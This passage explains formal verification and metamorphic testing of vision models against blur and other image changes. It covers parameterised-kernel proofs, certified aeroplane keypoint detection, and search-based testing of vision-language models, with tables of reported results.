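Formal verification aims to prove that a network gives an acceptable answer for every image in a defined set, including images that nobody has tested. A verifier calculates limits on each layer's possible outputs and uses them to calculate limits on the final answer. If these are too loose for a proof, the verifier can divide the set into smaller parts and try again.

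Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, apply this to blur. They start with a fixed kernel P, such as a motion blur of length 9, and a kernel called the identity, which leaves the image unchanged. A number z between 0 and 1 sets the mixture:

K(z) = (1 − z) · identity + z · P.

For a diagonal blur of length 3, the central weight is 1 − 2z/3 and the two other weights on the diagonal are z/3. Because blurring is a linear operation, the result is a simple blend:

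blurred image = (1 − z) · clean image + z · fully blurred image.

The whole range of images now depends on one number, z, instead of thousands of separate pixels. Brückner and Lomuscio add a layer to the front of the network that turns z into the blended image, and an ordinary verifier can then check the extended network. The verifier can split the range of z in half as often as necessary. Unlike bisection in a test, this doesn't skip any values, because the proof has to cover both halves.

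The next table shows how many of 50 small photographs the verifier proved safe under box blur, which replaces each pixel with the average of a square around it. The image classifier is ResNet-18, which has 11.7 million adjustable values.

| Range of z | 3 × 3 square | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 | 9 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 46 | 46 | 46 | 46 |
| 0 to 0.4 | 45 | 42 | 42 | 43 |
| 0 to 0.6 | 43 | 35 | 38 | 37 |
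| 0 to 0.8 | 37 | 24 | 22 | 22 |
| 0 to 1 | 32 | 22 | 14 | 10 |

The numbers can rise along a row but not down a column, because each range includes the ones above it. For z up to 0.6, the verifier proved 35 photographs safe with the 5 × 5 square and 38 with the 7 × 7 square. With the 5 × 5 square, it found an actual misclassification for each of the other 15 photographs, so at least three photographs must be safe with the larger square and unsafe with the smaller one. These reversals occur in a single classifier, without any detector or cropping, and don't depend on a faulty reference output.

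Direction also made a large difference. For small networks that recognize handwritten digits, the verifier proved 36 of 45 cases safe under vertical blur of length 9, but only 13 under blur along one diagonal. The diagonal blur was also about 41% longer, as in earlier blur tests.

#### What the proofs leave out

Each blur length and direction needs its own proof, so a proof for length 9 does not cover lengths 5 and 7. At z = 0.5, the kernel gives the central pixel a weight of 0.56 and each of the other eight a weight of 0.06. The image looks like a sharp picture with a faint smear over it, as if the camera had paused halfway through a long movement. A shorter movement that causes a blur of length 5 gives five pixels a weight of 0.2 each, which no value of z can produce.

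An earlier method covers, all at once, every kernel of a given size whose weights lie between 0 and 1. When Brückner and Lomuscio tried it on the same networks, it proved no cases safe, even for 3 × 3 kernels. The method lets each pixel take any value found in its neighbourhood, independently of the other pixels, so it allows many images that no blur could create.

*Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (2026) describes an intermediate method that also covers continuous ranges of direction. For angles from 0 to 30 degrees, one verifier proved 189 of 270 cases safe with the narrower method, which mixes fixed kernels, but only 98 with a broader set of kernels. The paper attributes the additional failures to angles that the fixed kernels leave out. But the broader set contains all the narrower one's kernels and many others, so it had to reveal at least as many failures,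 and some of the additional ones may come from kernels that don't match any straight movement.

Letting more of a kernel's weights vary also makes proofs harder to complete. In one series of 300 cases, the number left unfinished rose from 75 when a fifth of the weights could vary to 165 when all of them could.

Speed is less of an obstacle for a single kernel. The proofs for Brückner and Lomuscio's 50 photographs took one to four hours per setting. But all these proofs concern classifiers, whose answer is either right or wrong, while a proof for a pose model has to bound how far the keypoints can move.

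### Certified keypoints

In *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (2024), Luo, Wei and colleagues worked with Boeing engineers on a system that finds 23 keypoints on a parked aeroplane and uses them to calculate the aeroplane's position and orientation. They start from the error the user can accept, such as 10 degrees of rotation, and calculate how far each keypoint can move without exceeding it. They then treat every position on the keypoint grid as a category, which lets them use verifiers built for classifiers.

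The verifiers could check all the keypoints in one run, but they couldn't account for how one keypoint's acceptable error depends on the errors of the others. Each keypoint therefore needed its own error limit, one that was safe even if all the others were at their limits. Suppose the pose is acceptable as long as the errors of two keypoints add up to between −4 and 4 pixels. Limiting each error to 2 pixels in either direction guarantees this, but it also rules out errors of 3 and −1, which add up to only 2.

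*From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) removes this restriction by applying one joint rule to the errors of all the keypoints. The program looks for heatmaps, within the limits calculated for the network, whose peaks would together break this rule. If there are none, the keypoints are safe for every image in the set. The next table gives the share of images that passed when Luo and Liu added one object, such as a vehicle, beside the aeroplane. In the sampled test, they ran the network on 100 random images from the set.

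| Rotation tolerance | Sampled test | Joint proof | Separate limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 100% | 99.5% | 47.5% |
| 5° | 100% | 99.0% | 0% |
| 2° | 100% | 71.6% | 0% |
| 1° | 88.7% | 10.3% | 0% |

The tolerance for the aeroplane's position shrinks in the same proportion. At 1 degree, most images passed the sampled test but were not proved safe. The calculated limits include heatmaps that the network may never produce, so a failed proof doesn't show that the network is unsafe. Objects covering part of the aeroplane made proofs harder. With four such objects and a tolerance of 10 degrees, every image passed the sampled test, but the joint method proved only 51.6% safe and averaged almost four minutes per image.

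Here too, the guarantee covers every blend of the clean image and the altered ones, so it includes a half-transparent vehicle in one place but not a solid vehicle a metre to the left. Luo and colleagues say blends can represent motion blur, but neither paper tested it. Brightness changed by at most 2 levels out of 255 and contrast by at most 1%.

The strict guarantee applies only to the keypoints, because the step from keypoints to the aeroplane's pose uses a linear approximation. Luo and Liu's network is also small, with about 660,000 parameters and an input of 64 by 64 pixels, although the 2024 study included a version of ResNet-18 with 12 million parameters. Each proof needs the correct keypoint positions for its image, so someone must still label the images.

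Neither study covers a system that detects people and crops regions for later models. A proof for MediaPipe Holistic, which works this way, would have to account for every possible crop and confidence threshold. For now, a certificate for such a system could support a claim about one network and a few kernels, and tests would have to cover the rest.

### Searching for small changes that cause failures

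Real images often have several problems at once, such as blur, poor light and a tilted camera. Ten settings for each of six kinds of change give a million combinations, too many to run on every image. A search program can use the results so far to choose which combination to try next.

Yousaf, Arrieta and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Based Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software*, tested models that help robots find rubbish under water. Their program searches for combinations of image changes that alter the image little but the model's answer a lot. It can combine rotation, scaling, stronger contrast, lower resolution, a slanting distortion and a sideways shift. It keeps a group of candidate combinations and varies the best ones.

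They compared the guided search with random choices on 30 images, running each method ten times. For the model CLIP, the search found significantly better trade-offs on 16 images, and random choice did so on one. For BLIP, a model that returned counts of objects, the search did better on 11 images and random choice on seven. A guided search is therefore not always worth the effort, and trying random combinations is a sensible first step.

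The search was better than random selection at finding failures caused by a single change. About three quarters of its solutions for BLIP used only one change, and 93% of these altered the model's answer, compared with 38% of single changes chosen at random. Single-change failures are easier to investigate because the tester doesn't have to work out which of six changes caused the problem.

A changed answer can still be correct. Scaling alone accounted for 38% of the violations the search found in BLIP. If the program keeps the picture's size fixed, enlarging the contents by 30% pushes about 41% of the original area out of view, so a lower object count may be correct. Yousaf and colleagues did not check the violations against labels.

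The six changes did not include blur, but the method would suit it. Because the search keeps many candidates instead of narrowing a single range, it can still try a blur length of 5 after the model passes at 7. Testers can't estimate a failure rate from the results, because the search is designed to find failures. For that, they need a separate random sample of images with settings fixed in advance.

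### Cost, realism and harmless violations

Testing every combination of five blur lengths and four directions, plus the clean image, takes 21 runs per frame. At ten images per second, 835 frames (17,535 images) take about half an hour. The 55,775 sign-language frames take about 33 hours of computing, still far less than the 217 hours that people would need to correct the body keypoints. If this is too long, it is better to drop neighbouring video frames than blur settings, because near-identical frames add little evidence.

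Testers can also save time by running the strongest blur first and the weaker ones only on frames that pass. On the film frames, this would skip almost a quarter of the weaker runs under horizontal blur and still find every frame that fails at any tested length. However, testers would no longer know the failure rates for the weaker settings or how many failures recur.

The objection that test images look unrealistic is harder to answer, because artificial blur differs from real blur in several ways. De Silva and colleagues asked LLaVA, a model that can describe and judge images, to rate the realism of altered pictures by nine criteria, including lighting and texture. Such ratings can filter out obvious artefacts, but a picture can look natural and still have the wrong noise or blur. Comparison with real footage from the intended camera is a better check. If the system fails far more often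 on artificial blur than on real blur of similar length, the artificial failure rate is a poor estimate of the real one, although individual failures may still help locate a weak stage in the system.

Many violations will also not harm users. A fitness app that counts squats can tolerate a knee keypoint that jumps by a few centimetres, but a doctor measuring the knee's angle can't. The tester can therefore apply the metamorphic rule to the final result as well as the keypoints, by checking whether blur changes the squat count, the joint angle or the translated sentence.

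Checking only the final result can miss errors along the way. Valle and colleagues tested robots that follow instructions in everyday language, using 9,320 pairs of original and changed tasks. They recommend checking both that the robot completed its task and that its movement followed metamorphic rules, because a robot can pick up the right object and still take a poor or unsafe path. Similarly, a squat counter can reach the right total while losing the knee in every tenth frame, and might then miscount if the exercise is slightly faster.
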